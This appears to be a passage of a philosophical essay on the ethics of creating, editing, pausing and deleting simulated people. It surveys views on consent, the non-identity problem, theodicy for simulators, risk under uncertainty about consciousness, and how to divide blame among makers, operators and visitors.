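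We also can't assume that ordinary minds are readable. A commenter on the blogger jessicata's post *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025) sees no reason why knowing a brain's full physical state should let someone efficiently work out what is in the mind. The post assumes that nothing in the physical universe could break the encryption in a reasonable time. It acknowledges that no one has proved this kind of encryption secure, though researchers generally believe it is possible. Breaking the encryption would reveal whether the woman had been in pain without changing whether she was.

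### An hour that takes a thousand years

A slow machine might take 1,000 years to run the woman's hour of agony. The Global Priorities Institute lists as an open question whether the length of a good or bad experience should be measured by outside clocks or by how long it seems. By outside clocks, her agony would last about 8.8 million hours. An operator who ran the same ticks in one second would cut it to one second, and could claim to have reduced the harm.

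If her experience depends on the computation, as functionalists think, it makes more sense to count an hour of pain in both the fast and the slow run. Both runs go through the same states, and in both she remembers an hour of pain and her kitchen clock shows that an hour has passed.

Tomasik accepts an extreme version of this: a machine that performs one step every million years still supports a mind if it carries out the right algorithm. Nothing happens in the machine between steps, so it seems odd to say the woman is in pain during the gaps. But ordinary computers also work in separate steps, and we have no obvious place to draw a line between gaps of a billionth of a second and gaps of a million years. One step is presumably too little computation to produce pain. If the machine breaks down after a few steps, there may have been no agony, even though it ran for millions of years.

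A long run still counts as one run because the machine calculates each grid from a record of the one before. Suppose a fire destroys the record, and an unconnected computer on another continent happens to produce exactly the grid that should have come next. The two grids fit together as well as if one had caused the other, so on the dust theory the simulated woman's hour continues. Anyone who thinks that running a simulation matters should deny this, because otherwise unconnected grids that happened to match would be enough to burn her hand.

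## Deciding whether to start, alter or end a simulation with people in it

If running a simulation can create someone who suffers, the operator has to decide whether to run it. Once someone lives in it, the operator also has to decide whether to pause her, edit her memories or delete her, and can usually do so without her knowing. The decision to start is the hardest to judge because, before the simulation runs, there is nobody to make worse off.

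### People who would not otherwise exist

We usually say that an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. This covers a creator who copies a living woman's brain and puts the copy in a kitchen with a hot pan. The copy has a straightforward complaint, because the creator could have given that same copy a cold pan.

Suppose a creator starts a world with plagues in it, and many generations later a woman there falls ill. Without the plagues, different people would have survived, met and had children, and she would never have been born. If her life is worth living despite the illness, it is hard to say that the creator's choice left her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Shea (2017), in *The Problem of Evil in Virtual Worlds*, attributes it to Derek Parfit and connects it with the creation of simulated people. In a Life grid, one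 stray glider near the start might change who is born later, so the creator of a long-running world could make this excuse for almost any early decision.

One reply is to compare worlds instead of individuals. If the creator could have started a world with as many people and no plagues, the plague world was the worse choice, even though it made none of its inhabitants worse off. This comparison takes very little foresight. Nobody can predict one inhabitant's life in detail, but Shea points out that anyone can predict that the average person will fare worse in a zombie apocalypse than in a rich world devoted to art and science.

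The comparison shows that the creator acted wrongly, but not that the creator wronged the woman. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that simulated people can have complaints of their own. They imagine a company that builds Emma, a brain emulation based on scans of thousands of volunteers. The company frightens her, deceives her and erases her memories until her goals suit its purposes. Its defence is that her life is good on balance and that it would never have made her without this treatment. Bradley and Saad answer with Schwitzgebel's example of a man who steals $1,000 from a colleague. He can't justify the theft by pointing out that he once supported a large pay rise for her.

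The example works best if the benefit and the injury are separate, as the pay rise and the theft are. They are separate in Emma's case, because the company could have made her and then treated her better. The woman in the plague world would not exist without the plagues, so comparing worlds seems the better reply in her case. But even her creator's excuse covers only what happened before she was born. If the operator could cure her and doesn't, the same woman is worse off than she would have been.

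### Lives worth living, and consent

A creator can't appeal to the non-identity problem if the inhabitants would be better off never existing. Shea thinks it is wrong to create a world whose inhabitants have, on average, lives not worth living. But a world can pass that test and still contain terrible lives. Suppose we could score lives, with zero for one that is neither good nor bad. If 990 people have lives that score 10 and ten have lives of torment that score −500, the average is 4.9, so the world passes. Bradley and Saad deny that a benefit in one life can make up for a wrong in another, so on their view the 990 good lives do nothing to excuse the ten bad ones.

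Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest a stricter goal, which is to design minds and their surroundings so that the minds spend almost all their time above the point where experience turns from bad to good, and no time far below it. If the woman had eighty good years and one hour of agony, her life would be well worth living but would not meet this goal. Most human lives don't meet it either. We don't blame parents for that, because they can't have a child who is immune to agony, but a creator could perhaps make a mind that is.

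Simulated people can't consent to being created, but neither can children, so the lack of consent can't by itself make creating them wrong unless having children is wrong too, as a few philosophers believe. Bostrom and Shulman propose instead that creators should design and treat minds so that they are likely to approve of having been created. They add that we should avoid creating a mind that is likely to be miserable even if it would approve, because its creator could have designed it to approve.

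A person can at least consent before her brain is scanned and copied. Bostrom and Shulman think that emulation can count as survival, much like waking from a coma, in which case she is deciding for herself. If the emulation is a new person, she is deciding for somebody else, as a parent does, but her consent could affect far more people than a parent's. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant individual could copy itself until there was an enormous underclass of workers who had all "consented".

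### Parents and experimenters

Creating a simulated person resembles having a child in some ways and experimenting on a human subject in others. Gualeni (2020), in *Artificial Beings Worthy of Moral Consideration in Virtual Environments*, compares developers to parents but notes that developers have more control because they design the world as well as the person.

Bradley and Saad point out further differences between Emma's case and parenthood. The company makes her for its own purposes and doesn't plan to love her. It can foresee what it will do to her, most of which is not for her benefit. Many people also find that raising children is an important part of a good life, but a company has no life to improve. The comparison with parenthood therefore fits a creator who wants the inhabitants to do well for their own sake and intends to go on looking after them, but not one who fills a town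 with people to see how a disease spreads.

That operator is more like an experimenter. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, advise researchers to ask whether the systems they study are likely to have rights more like those of humans or of animals. Research on humans usually requires consent and an effort to keep risks low. Research on animals follows the "three Rs": replacing animals with something that can't suffer, reducing their number, and refining the procedure so it hurts less.

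The animal rules would suit a simulated fly, if it could ever suffer. An experimenter could use a cruder model, run it fewer times or weaken the punishment signal. The woman in the grid could understand a request for consent, so the human rules suit her better. Her operator may not want to ask, because people who know they are in an experiment behave differently, but the same is true of human subjects. An emulated volunteer is an easier case, because she remembers agreeing to the experiment and the operator can ask her when she wakes whether she still agrees.

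Neither comparison fits the start of a world in which people might evolve after a billion ticks, because there is nobody yet to raise or ask. Both start to apply once the operator knows that people have appeared.

### Excuses for letting suffering in

The creator of a world faces a version of an old problem in theology, which is why a good and all-powerful God would allow evil. Shea considers a user who moves into a simulated world because she wants to make a real difference to the people there, which she can do only if things can go badly for them. His argument runs as follows:

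1. Any world that this user would find worth creating contains a significant amount of suffering.
2. It is wrong to create such a world if one could create a world with less suffering.
3. The user could create a world with less suffering.
4. So it is wrong to create any world that she would find worth creating.

Shea asks only that human creators make a world they could make without deserving blame, not the best possible world, because they don't claim to be perfect. He then tests the excuses theologians have offered on God's behalf.

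One such excuse is that inhabitants who are free to make their own choices will sometimes hurt each other. Critics reply that God could have picked a world in which everybody freely chooses well, but no human creator could find such a world. A program that prevented every injury would have to detect people's wellbeing from the computer's memory, and it would leave the user with little of importance to do. Shea accepts that some cruelty may therefore be unavoidable. But a creator who sets up a war, or gives people violent tempers, could have chosen peaceful conditions and gentler characters. The inhabitants' freedom also doesn't explain earthquakes and diseases.

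In one sense, a simulated world is realistic if it follows regular laws. People need such laws to plan a harvest or a career, but the laws will sometimes lead to accidents, such as a rock falling on someone. An operator might try to make exceptions only where nobody would notice, but Shea thinks this would require predicting everything the inhabitants' scientists might later discover. The need for regular laws excuses some harm, but not harm the creator builds into the world's starting state, which the laws don't determine. The rule of Conway's Game of Life doesn't require smallpox, so a creator who includes it in the starting pattern can't use the rule as an excuse. Shea suggests leaving out some germs and predators, and limiting how fast animals breed.

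In the other sense, a simulation is realistic if it matches our world or history, including its plagues and massacres. Realism of this kind does not excuse including them unless the match serves some further purpose, usually gaining knowledge.

The theologian John Hick argued that hardship lets people become better, a process he called soul-building. Shea thinks human creators are not capable of designing a world that does this. A creator could perhaps arrange some difficulties that make people braver or kinder, such as a hard climb or a failed exam. But a baby who dies of a fever learns nothing from it, and a creator who includes the fever to improve the neighbours is using the baby for other people's benefit.

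Some creators might promise to make up for the suffering later, which Shea imagines them doing with an afterlife of endless pleasure. He compares this to Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give users any pleasant experiences they liked, and which most people say they would refuse to enter. A more meaningful afterlife would need new people to share it, and they might need compensation too.

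The best excuse for running a simulation in which people suffer is the knowledge gained from it. Shea allows that research might justify some suffering if it helped people in other worlds. Gualeni (2021), in *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, supposes that our own world is a simulation with benevolent creators and asks why we suffer. Ours may have been the first simulation to produce beings who matter morally, which nobody expected. The creators may have judged that what they would learn was worth the suffering, or someone may have left the simulation running and forgotten about it.

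Forgetting a world full of people is negligence, so it explains their suffering but doesn't excuse it. Being the first to make such a world is a reasonable excuse, but Gualeni says the creators could use it only once, because after seeing what happened they would have to stop making such worlds. The excuse also doesn't apply to anyone who knew beforehand that people might appear.

Complete control over a simulation doesn't let its creators foresee everything that will happen in it. An operator can set every cell in Conway's Game of Life by hand and still have to run it to find out what happens. Creators could therefore still appeal to a need for knowledge, which Gualeni doubts on the grounds that they would already know everything in the simulation. That excuse is weaker when a simulation without sufferers would answer the same question. To learn how a disease spreads, it may be enough to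 simulate figures that move about and infect each other but feel nothing. An operator who wanted to know how grief changes a person might need somebody to grieve. The need for knowledge gives a reason to create a sufferer only in cases like that, and the operator would still have to explain why nobody asked for the sufferer's consent.

### Would decent simulators have made our world?

Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, uses the problem of evil to argue that we probably don't live in a simulation. Following Chalmers, he says simulators would have great power over their world and could learn almost anything that happened in it. If they were also decent, they would not have filled it with pointless suffering. Chalmers says it would clearly be wrong to create a million conscious beings who were in agony for their whole lives.

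Facal expects simulators to be decent because he thinks only a highly cooperative civilisation could build such a simulation. Cooperation requires members of a civilisation to treat one another well, and he thinks this concern tends to spread to outsiders. For example, many countries have abolished slavery and torture, given women the vote and begun to protect animals. A civilisation far ahead of ours would probably have extended its concern to simulated people.

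He considers several ways in which decent simulators might still have produced our world:

- They might not be able to intervene once it was running. Facal replies that they would have built in an automatic stop in case the suffering became unbearable.
- One cruel individual might have made it. Facal thinks that simulating a universe would take the resources of many people.
- Our suffering might be buying a greater benefit in their world. Facal suggests that they could have got the benefit from inhabitants who can't suffer.

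He accepts that each story might be true. His main point is that every added detail makes the simulation hypothesis less likely, though he doesn't try to estimate by how much.

The weakest step in Facal's argument is from cooperation to kindness. People treat those they cooperate with well because they need them, but nobody outside a closed simulation needs the people in it. Humans are cooperative and have widened their concern for others, yet Bostrom and Shulman point out that we also mistreat animals on a massive scale in factory farms. Facal's evidence makes cruel or indifferent simulators somewhat less likely, but not by enough for us to infer much about whether we live in a simulation.

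His argument is more useful as advice to human creators. Anyone who agrees that no decent simulator would have made our world must also agree that it would be wrong for us to make another like it. A creator who copies our world chooses to include its famines and cancers. Parents make no such choice when they have children, so the argument doesn't condemn them.

### Games and training worlds

Many people would want to use simulated inhabitants for entertainment or practice, and Gualeni asks whether this could ever be acceptable. Violent games and training exercises in which inhabitants get hurt are easy to reject. He also considers a game like tennis or pool in which the simulated opponents are talented and have moral standing. Nobody attacks them, but the developer limits how well they can play so that human customers enjoy themselves, and the opponents might find this deeply frustrating.

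Gualeni argues that any world made only for human purposes will damage or frustrate its inhabitants. Because developers can avoid this by leaving out beings with moral standing, he concludes that it is wrong to include them. A developer might respond by making opponents who love losing. Gualeni compares this to a lobotomy, because it cuts them off from most of what they might have wanted. But a lobotomy takes something away from an existing person, and an opponent who loved losing from the start never had any wider wishes that could be taken away. This is the non-identity problem again. Bostrom and Shulman don't think it is generally wrong to give a mind particular motives, though some ways of doing it may be wrong.

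They do rule out creating minds that suffer for entertainment. A happy simulated actor may play a character in pain, as human actors do, as long as the acting doesn't create a second mind inside the actor that really suffers.

Gualeni's own solution is a kind of contract under which inhabitants would learn what a world was like before entering it and could leave whenever they wanted. This would work for a simulated person who already lives somewhere else and takes a job in a game. It works less well for the woman in the grid, who began her life there and so couldn't learn about it beforehand. She could leave without dying only if the operator had somewhere to send her, such as another simulation or a robot body.

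Shea thinks the contract also requires honesty, so creators must give inhabitants some way to find out the truth about their world, just as parents shouldn't hide important facts about family genes from their adult children. The user may want privacy, or want her neighbours to treat her as an equal rather than a goddess, but Shea thinks this matters much less than the inhabitants' interest in knowing the truth.

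### A 1 per cent chance of 10,000 victims

Most operators wouldn't know whether the people in their simulations were conscious. Suppose health officials want to simulate an epidemic in a town of 10,000 people. Every inhabitant will get an illness that causes her a week of severe pain if she is conscious. The officials think there is a 1 per cent chance that the inhabitants are conscious, and that either all of them are or none are. The results would spare 150 real people a week of the same pain.

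An expected value is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Here the expected harm is 1 per cent of 10,000 weeks of pain, or 100 weeks. The officials can compare this with the expected harm from simulating half the town, or from using simple moving dots that certainly feel nothing. This example assumes that both alternatives would give somewhat less useful results.

| Option | Weeks of pain spared | Expected weeks of pain caused | Balance |
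|---|---|---|---|
| Whole town | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Half the town | 120 | 50 | 70 |
| Moving dots | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Simulating the whole town is better than doing nothing, but using the dots is best, even though they spare the fewest patients. If the dots and the smaller town were not options, the decision would depend on the estimated 1 per cent chance of consciousness. At 1.5 per cent, the expected harm of simulating the whole town would equal the benefit, and at 2 per cent the officials should refuse, but nobody can estimate the chance that precisely.

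The calculation also treats a 1 per cent chance of hurting 10,000 people as no worse than certainly hurting 100. If officials deliberately infected 100 people without their consent to spare 150 others, we would call it a crime. A defender of the simulation could reply that imposing a small risk is different from imposing a certain injury, and that we let people drive even though some of them will hit pedestrians. But drivers don't usually intend to hit anyone, while whoever runs the simulation intends to do something that will hurt everyone in it if they are people.

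A precautionary rule gives more weight to avoiding the worst outcome. The strictest version forbids any simulation that might contain victims until someone shows that it doesn't. That would stop the officials, but it would also stop many harmless programs, because no test can clear every program with nobody in it. A milder version treats inhabitants as conscious if the chance that they are is above a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 per cent, the officials would have to weigh 10,000 weeks of pain against 150 and would refuse, but at 5 per cent they could ignore the inhabitants. A small change in the estimated chance of consciousness could therefore move 10,000 people from full protection to none.

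Expected-value reasoning has no such jump, but tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes can dominate it. Suppose someone says there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that your spreadsheet contains 10¹⁸ beings in agony. The expected number of victims is a million, so you should apparently close the spreadsheet even if a hospital needs it. If someone else then claims an equally tiny chance that closing it will prevent 10²⁰ happy lives, you should apparently keep it open, so the decision depends on who makes up the largest number.

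Ignoring all chances below about one in a million would prevent this, but it would also let operators split a large risk into parts small enough to ignore. If ten million operators each ran a separate program with an independent one-in-ten-million chance of containing a victim, each could ignore the risk, even though the chance that at least one program contained a victim would be about 63 per cent. A better reply is to ask what evidence supports the number. Respectable theories imply that a detailed brain emulation would be conscious, which gives us reason to take that possibility seriously. The claim about the spreadsheet has no such support, and we have no more reason to believe it than its opposite. This test doesn't give an exact cut-off, but it lets the officials worry about their 1 per cent without worrying about every spreadsheet.

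Butlin and Lappas propose five principles for organisations whose research might create conscious AI systems, intentionally or not. Organisations should prioritise research that helps prevent the mistreatment of conscious AI systems and explains the risks and benefits of AI consciousness. They should develop conscious systems only if this contributes significantly to those aims and they have effective ways to minimise suffering. They should proceed in small steps, assessing each system and consulting outside experts before going further. They should share what they learn, except for details that would help irresponsible people build conscious systems. They should not make overconfident public claims, including the claim that their systems couldn't possibly be conscious.

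Under these principles, the officials would have to start with a few inhabitants and study them before simulating a town. If the officials came to expect the inhabitants to be conscious, the benefit to patients would not justify the simulation, because for now Butlin and Lappas accept only projects that help us understand and protect such beings. It is less clear what the officials should do if they put the chance of consciousness at 1 per cent, because the principles set no minimum probability for the restrictions to apply.

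The philosopher Thomas Metzinger goes further and wants a worldwide moratorium on this kind of research. Butlin and Lappas agree that the research could help careless people build systems that suffer. But they think developers may create conscious systems by accident anyway, and the research could show them how to avoid it. For example, if we knew something that every conscious system must have, we could build useful systems without it. Conscium, an organisation Lappas belongs to, paid for Butlin's work on the principles. Butlin and Lappas both accept that research organisations need independent auditors, because the organisations' incentives may change.

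### Pausing, saving, resetting, editing and deleting

Once the woman exists, the operator can do several things to her that nobody can do to us.

Pausing a simulated person takes nothing from her that she could notice, as long as everyone she knows is paused too. If she has friends outside the simulation, she loses ten years of their company in a ten-year pause. A pause is also harmless only if somebody ends it, because an operator who never restarts the simulation has taken as much from her as one who deletes her.

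Saving a copy of a simulated person's state takes nothing from her directly and protects her against accidents, but it also creates a file that other people can steal. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg's warning that someone could illicitly copy an emulation without being detected. A thief could start the copy on another machine and do anything to her there. She therefore has an interest in who keeps the file, even while nobody is running it.

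Resetting a simulated person to an earlier state takes away everything she has learned and decided since then. Bradley and Saad describe a company that routinely does this to Emma, a simulated office worker. It finds that she is most productive when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday, so it keeps returning her to states like that. Each morning may be pleasant, but she can never finish a project or grow tired of the job and leave.

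If an operator resets a whole world to its state thirty years earlier and changes something, everyone under thirty disappears, and the people born after the reset will probably be different people. An operator who resets a world to prevent a disaster may therefore erase more people than the disaster killed.

Gualeni suggests that creators with complete control could rewind a simulation and edit out the suffering, so that the inhabitants would "unexperience" it. But this would not undo pain that had already happened, just as restoring a backup does not undo torture. Gualeni makes nearly the same point about a simulation that a computer generates all at once, with its whole history already in it. Editing that history, he says, would produce a different simulation and leave the original experiences as they were. The same is true of a history that a computer generates step by step.

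Editing memories can help or harm. The woman might ask the operator to remove a memory that gives her nightmares. But an operator who burned her could also remove the memory to hide it, and she would then not know what had happened to her or be able to complain about it. Changing her wishes is even more dangerous, because it can make her approve of whatever the operator has done, which makes her agreement afterwards worthless.

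Bostrom and Shulman suggest asking an earlier version of her whether she approves of the edit. The operator saves her before making the change, then shows the saved version its effects and lets her approve or veto it. That way, her approval can't be a result of the edit. But somebody has to run the edited woman for a while to show the effects, and after a veto the operator would have two women and would have to decide which of them to keep.

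Deleting her takes away her whole future. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that whenever someone ends a run of one of the most advanced AI systems, they save its full state, or at least enough information to reconstruct it. They suggest spending around 0.1 per cent of the running costs on storage. Saving the woman's state would make ending her run closer to a pause, though she would benefit only if somebody restarted her.

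An operator might defend deleting Emma by saying that she was dangerous, or that she would only have suffered if she had lived. Bradley and Saad reject the first defence, a claim of self-defence, partly because her makers knew the danger when they created her. They think the second is more promising, but an operator who uses it admits that her makers had harmed her so badly that she was better off dead.

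Ending a whole world raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Facal's automatic stop is meant to be merciful, but Gualeni points out that a moral civilisation might regard switching off an inhabited simulation as comparable to genocide. A stop that deleted everybody would kill the happy along with those in agony. Pausing and saving the world would be better, because it would end the pain at once and the operator could still undo it. The operator would then have time to find out who was suffering and whether a cure was possible. A pause would also help an operator who can no longer pay for electricity, because storing a world costs much less than running it. Starting a simulation without planning for running out of money is irresponsible.

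### Living at one operator's mercy

Even if an operator never does any of these things, the woman's life depends on that restraint. Chomanski thinks this is a moral problem in itself. He starts from Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, under which you are vulnerable to someone if you lack something you need to flourish, you can get it only from them, and they are free to withhold it. The vulnerability is less severe if the thing matters less, if more people can supply it, or if rules limit their freedom to refuse. The woman needs the operator for everything, has nobody else to turn to, and has no rules to protect her.

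A creator makes the woman vulnerable without her consent, and she may remain so her whole life. Small children are nearly as vulnerable as she is, but they grow out of it, and adults choose to be vulnerable when they fall in love or board a plane.

To test whether this makes it wrong to create her, Chomanski imagines a genie making an offer to a man called Balthasar. The genie will turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but she will have an implant that lets Balthasar, and nobody else, change her personality or kill her by pressing a button. In a world where everyone always does what justice requires, Balthasar may accept. In a world where most people enjoy making others suffer, he must refuse. Real people are somewhere in between, so Chomanski concludes that the answer depends on which institutions limit what Balthasar can do.

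He considers licensing creators, monitoring them and punishing abuse, but points out that the regulators would be as imperfect as the operators. He cites studies that found no effect of child-protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and says there is little solid evidence that ethics boards protect research subjects. He prefers competition. Emulations could earn money, pay a protection agency and switch to another if it served them badly. They might also be able to choose their citizenship, so that governments would compete to treat them well.

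The evidence Chomanski cites gives reason to doubt the existing institutions, but it doesn't show that his agencies would do better, since nobody has tried them. The agencies would also help only people who could work for outsiders and ask for help. The woman in a closed grid has no money that anyone outside would accept, and she may not know that an outside exists. An operator who could edit her wishes could also make her content with a useless agency.

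Chomanski sees a similar problem for emulated animals, which can't sign contracts. He suggests letting other people sue on the animals' behalf and keep part of the damages, though he worries that this would give those people a reason to hope for abuse. The same arrangement could protect people in closed grids, if anyone could discover what was happening to them. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital mind that could inspect a private computer with full access, report only whether a crime is taking place, and then discard its memories of the inspection. If the operator had encrypted the grid, the inspector would also need the key.

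## Assigning responsibility for harm inside a simulation

An inspector who opened the grid and found the woman with a burnt hand would still have to work out who was to blame. The rule's designer, the person who chose the starting pattern, the person running the program and the computer's owner may be four different people. It is natural to start with whoever made her, because there is a good case that makers owe more to the beings they make than to strangers.

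### What makers owe

Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that anyone who deliberately creates an artificial being with a human-like mind takes on responsibility for its welfare. The maker has to support it, or at least release it with a fair chance of a decent life. Makers usually choose some of its features, perhaps even how happy it is by default, so they have a duty not to choose features that doom it to pointless misery. Someone who buys such a being and switches it on, or who takes it over from an earlier keeper, has similar duties.

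Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, make the same argument about artificial life, a field whose researchers build lifelike systems from software, robots or chemicals. They give two grounds for the special duties. The first is an analogy with parents, who owe their children care partly because they are responsible for the children's existence. The second, which extends Chomanski's point about vulnerability, is that makers and keepers leave a being dependent on them without its consent.

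These grounds can apply to different people. Trurl made the simulated subjects in Lem's story, but they depend on Excelsius, who operates the controls. Adoption suggests that dependence is enough for responsibility, since adoptive parents owe full care to a child they did not create. But creating someone seems to count as well. A maker may hand the work of care to somebody else but has to choose that person carefully, which Trurl failed to do when he gave his subjects to a tyrant.

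A special duty makes a practical difference when someone can't help everybody. Suppose two computers, each running an inhabited world, are in a burning building, and the operator of one of them can carry out only one machine. If she owed all the inhabitants the same, she could toss a coin. If she has special duties to her own, she should save them, as a father may save his own child first.

### The claim that inhabitants owe their makers

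Some people would reverse the duty and say that inhabitants owe their creator everything, so they have no grounds for complaint whatever the creator does. Schwitzgebel and Garza call this the objection from existential debt. In their example, a man builds a robot with a human-like mind for $1,000 and pays $10 a month to maintain it. After a couple of years, he would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. The robot protests that it is as worthy of continued existence as he is. He replies that the robot is an ingrate, since it owes him its life, and that he has no obligations to it.

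This sounds less outrageous when compared with farming. A steer grazes happily on green hills until the rancher kills it for meat. The rancher would never have bred the steer if he couldn't kill it, so it could only have had this life with this death, and the two together were good for it. The man can say the same about his robot, since he would not have built it if he had to keep paying $10 a month forever.

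Schwitzgebel and Garza reply with the case of a couple, Ana and Vijay, whose son lives happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday, they decide they would rather buy a boat than keep paying for him. They can't easily find anyone else to take him, so they kill him painlessly. Their excuse is that he had eight good years, and that they would not have had a child if they had known the expense would last until he was eighteen. This excuse has the same form as the rancher's, but it plainly does not justify killing the child. Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure what to say about the steer, but they think the case of a being with a human-like mind is like the child's.

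The reply relies on our reaction to the story, but there is also a reason for that reaction. By the time Ana and Vijay decide, they can no longer choose never to have had a son. They can only keep him or kill him, and killing him takes away everything he had to look forward to. What they would have chosen nine years earlier doesn't change that. It is also odd to say the son owes a debt, because people normally owe one only if they agreed to borrow, and nobody can agree to be born. An operator who tires of the electricity bill has even less excuse than Ana and Vijay, because the operator can save the woman's state cheaply and leave her with a future.

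Schwitzgebel and Garza reject the defense that the woman is a file on her creator's computer and therefore his property. They argue that lowering her moral standing because the law calls her property would be about as odious as slavery, which was also legal.

### Parents, pet owners and gods

Schwitzgebel and Garza think the comparison with parents works best if the new being can't survive without its maker and the maker shapes its character as it grows. It works less well if the being has mature judgement from the start. A creator who decided what such a person might read or whom she might marry would be treating an adult as a child. The comparison also weakens with numbers, because an operator can't know and love three million inhabitants the way a mother can three children, and can only do the sort of thing a government does, such as keeping the water clean. And if people evolve thousands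 of generations after the start, the creator is more like a remote ancestor than a parent, and hardly anyone thinks we have parental duties to our descendants in the year 30,000.

Pet owners, like operators, have complete charge of a dependent creature that they may not have brought into existence. But an owner may train a dog, neuter it, or have a vet put it down without its agreement, because it could not understand the choice. The comparison would suit a simulated mouse better than the woman in the grid, who could understand such choices.

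Employment is a poor model for responsibility toward simulated people, because employers generally owe employees too little and employees can resign. Schwitzgebel and Garza think the comparison could fit an artificial being that can support itself and willingly takes a job.

Schwitzgebel and Garza prefer to compare the manager of a simulated world to a god. The manager might adjust the inhabitants' minds, send disasters, raise the dead, or go back to a saved state and change the past. If the inhabitants had a word for "god", it might literally refer to this person. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that the manager would have a god's obligations, which probably include making sure that nobody in the world suffers needlessly.

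An operator differs from the God of most theology mainly in knowledge. That God knows everything, whereas an operator may be a student who doesn't know what is happening in most of the grid and can therefore sometimes plead ignorance. Believers also tend to think that they owe God worship and obedience. Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument gives an operator no claim to either, because it derives duties, but no authority, from power. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel expect that the right duties will not exactly match those of any familiar relationship, and will vary with the kind of being and how it came about.

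### Four tests and five kinds of harm

Special duties determine who should have taken care. To divide the blame for a particular harm, we can ask whether each person involved caused it, whether they could have foreseen or prevented it, and whether they intended it.

People are responsible for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and could have done something about it. Harms they could have foreseen include those they would have known about if they had bothered to look. Intending a harm is also different from expecting it. A dentist expects to cause pain but would be pleased if the drill didn't hurt, whereas a torturer whose method didn't hurt would look for another one, because pain is the aim.

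**Deliberate cruelty.** An operator who heats the pan to watch the woman burn her hand meets all four tests. A visiting user who pays to see it also intends the harm and helps to bring it about. An owner who only rented out the computers can't know what is in the grid if the operator has encrypted it, and so has a defence until somebody shows them good evidence of the cruelty. The owner should then insist on a pause and a saved copy rather than just cut the power. The person who chose the starting grid is to blame only if the cruelty was predictable, as it was when Trurl built a set of controls for Excelsius.

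**Disease that follows from the rules.** The rule of Conway's Game of Life refers only to live neighbours, and nobody could have predicted smallpox from it. But a creator might design a rule under which living things copy themselves with frequent errors. Cancers and new infections would then be likely, and the designer could foresee them without knowing who would fall ill, just as a car maker who fits weak brakes can foresee injuries without knowing who will be hurt. The designer might answer that evolution needs copying errors, so a safer rule could have produced no people at all. That is a serious defence if the errors were no more common than evolution required. Whether a creator intends the disease depends on why they run the world. A researcher who wants to study an epidemic intends that people catch the disease, because the study fails if they stay well, while someone who runs the world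 to hear its music only tolerates it. An operator who could cure the sick but doesn't intervene has allowed their illness, and has to show that a cure would do more damage than the disease.

Someone who starts a simulation from a randomly filled grid cannot foresee whether anything capable of suffering will evolve. That excuse weakens once patterns in the grid start to avoid damage and learn from it, because a careful operator would then look more closely. From that point on, the operator is responsible for any suffering that pausing the simulation would have prevented. Researchers in artificial life have less excuse, because those who spend years selecting for richer behaviour should expect it to emerge. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel point out that their field aims to create increasingly sophisticated lifeforms, so it ought to work out its obligations in advance.

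**Violence between inhabitants.** If one inhabitant stabs another, the attacker may meet all four tests. The people outside may have made the stabbing more likely, or may have been able to stop it, so their shares of the responsibility are harder to judge.

**People created unknowingly.** Suppose a customer asks a program how her mother would take the news of a death in the family. To answer well, the program runs a model of the mother detailed enough to grieve. The customer caused this but could not have known it would happen. The developer might have known, since Yudkowsky described the danger in 2008, and could have limited the models' detail or screened them with a cautious test. Nobody intended the grief, so the developer's fault would be negligence. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend that designers avoid making beings whose moral status is unclear, and a developer who ignored this advice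 would be knowingly putting someone else at risk. The program might also be responsible if it chose to build the model and could weigh the reasons for and against doing so, but that would not excuse a developer who had let it make such decisions unsupervised.

### The Khan and the people outside

To examine violence between inhabitants in more detail, suppose that Yudkowsky's Khan appears in a Life world. Conway devised the rule. A builder chose the starting grid for a history exhibition and filled it with horses, bows and rival clans. An operator runs the world, watches it on a screen that shows the cells as scenes, and can pause it at any time. A company rents out the computers. A visitor takes part through a simulated body, which the operator's software moves by changing cells.

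On Monday the Khan massacres a village. The operator finds it fascinating and lets the program run. On Wednesday an assistant sends the company a recording, and the company replies that what its customers compute is their own business. On Thursday the visitor, who is bored, tells the Khan where the people of a second village are hiding, and on Friday the Khan kills them all.

| Party | Caused Friday's deaths? | Could foresee them? | Could prevent them? | Intended them? | Responsibility |
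|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conway | Only by devising the rule | No | No | No | None |
| Builder | Yes, by setting up armed rivals | Killing in general, but not this massacre | Only before the run | No | Some, for a careless design |
| Operator | Yes, by keeping the world running | Yes, from Monday | Yes, by pausing | No | Heavy |
| Company | Only by supplying the computers | Yes, from Wednesday | Yes, by insisting on a pause | No | Some, from Wednesday |
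| Visitor | Yes, by revealing the hiding place | Yes | Yes, by keeping quiet | Only if the visitor wanted a massacre | Heavy, as an accomplice |
| Khan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full, as the murderer |

The table is based on the assumption that everyone outside knew the villagers could suffer. In practice, they might say they thought the villagers couldn't, though the Khan can hardly say that about people he has lived among. How far this excuses them depends on the evidence they had. A hunter who fires into a rustling bush can't escape blame by saying he thought it was probably a deer. The visitor, who has talked with the villagers and heard them beg, has less excuse than the company, which has seen one recording. Someone who deliberately avoided finding out has the least excuse.

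### Doing harm and allowing it

The operator may say that the Khan did the killing and they only let it happen. Many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Pushing a child into a pond seems worse than failing to pull him out, and few people think they are murderers for not giving to a charity that would have saved a life. Strict consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, think this distinction doesn't matter in itself. If they are right, the defence fails, but it has problems even if they are wrong.

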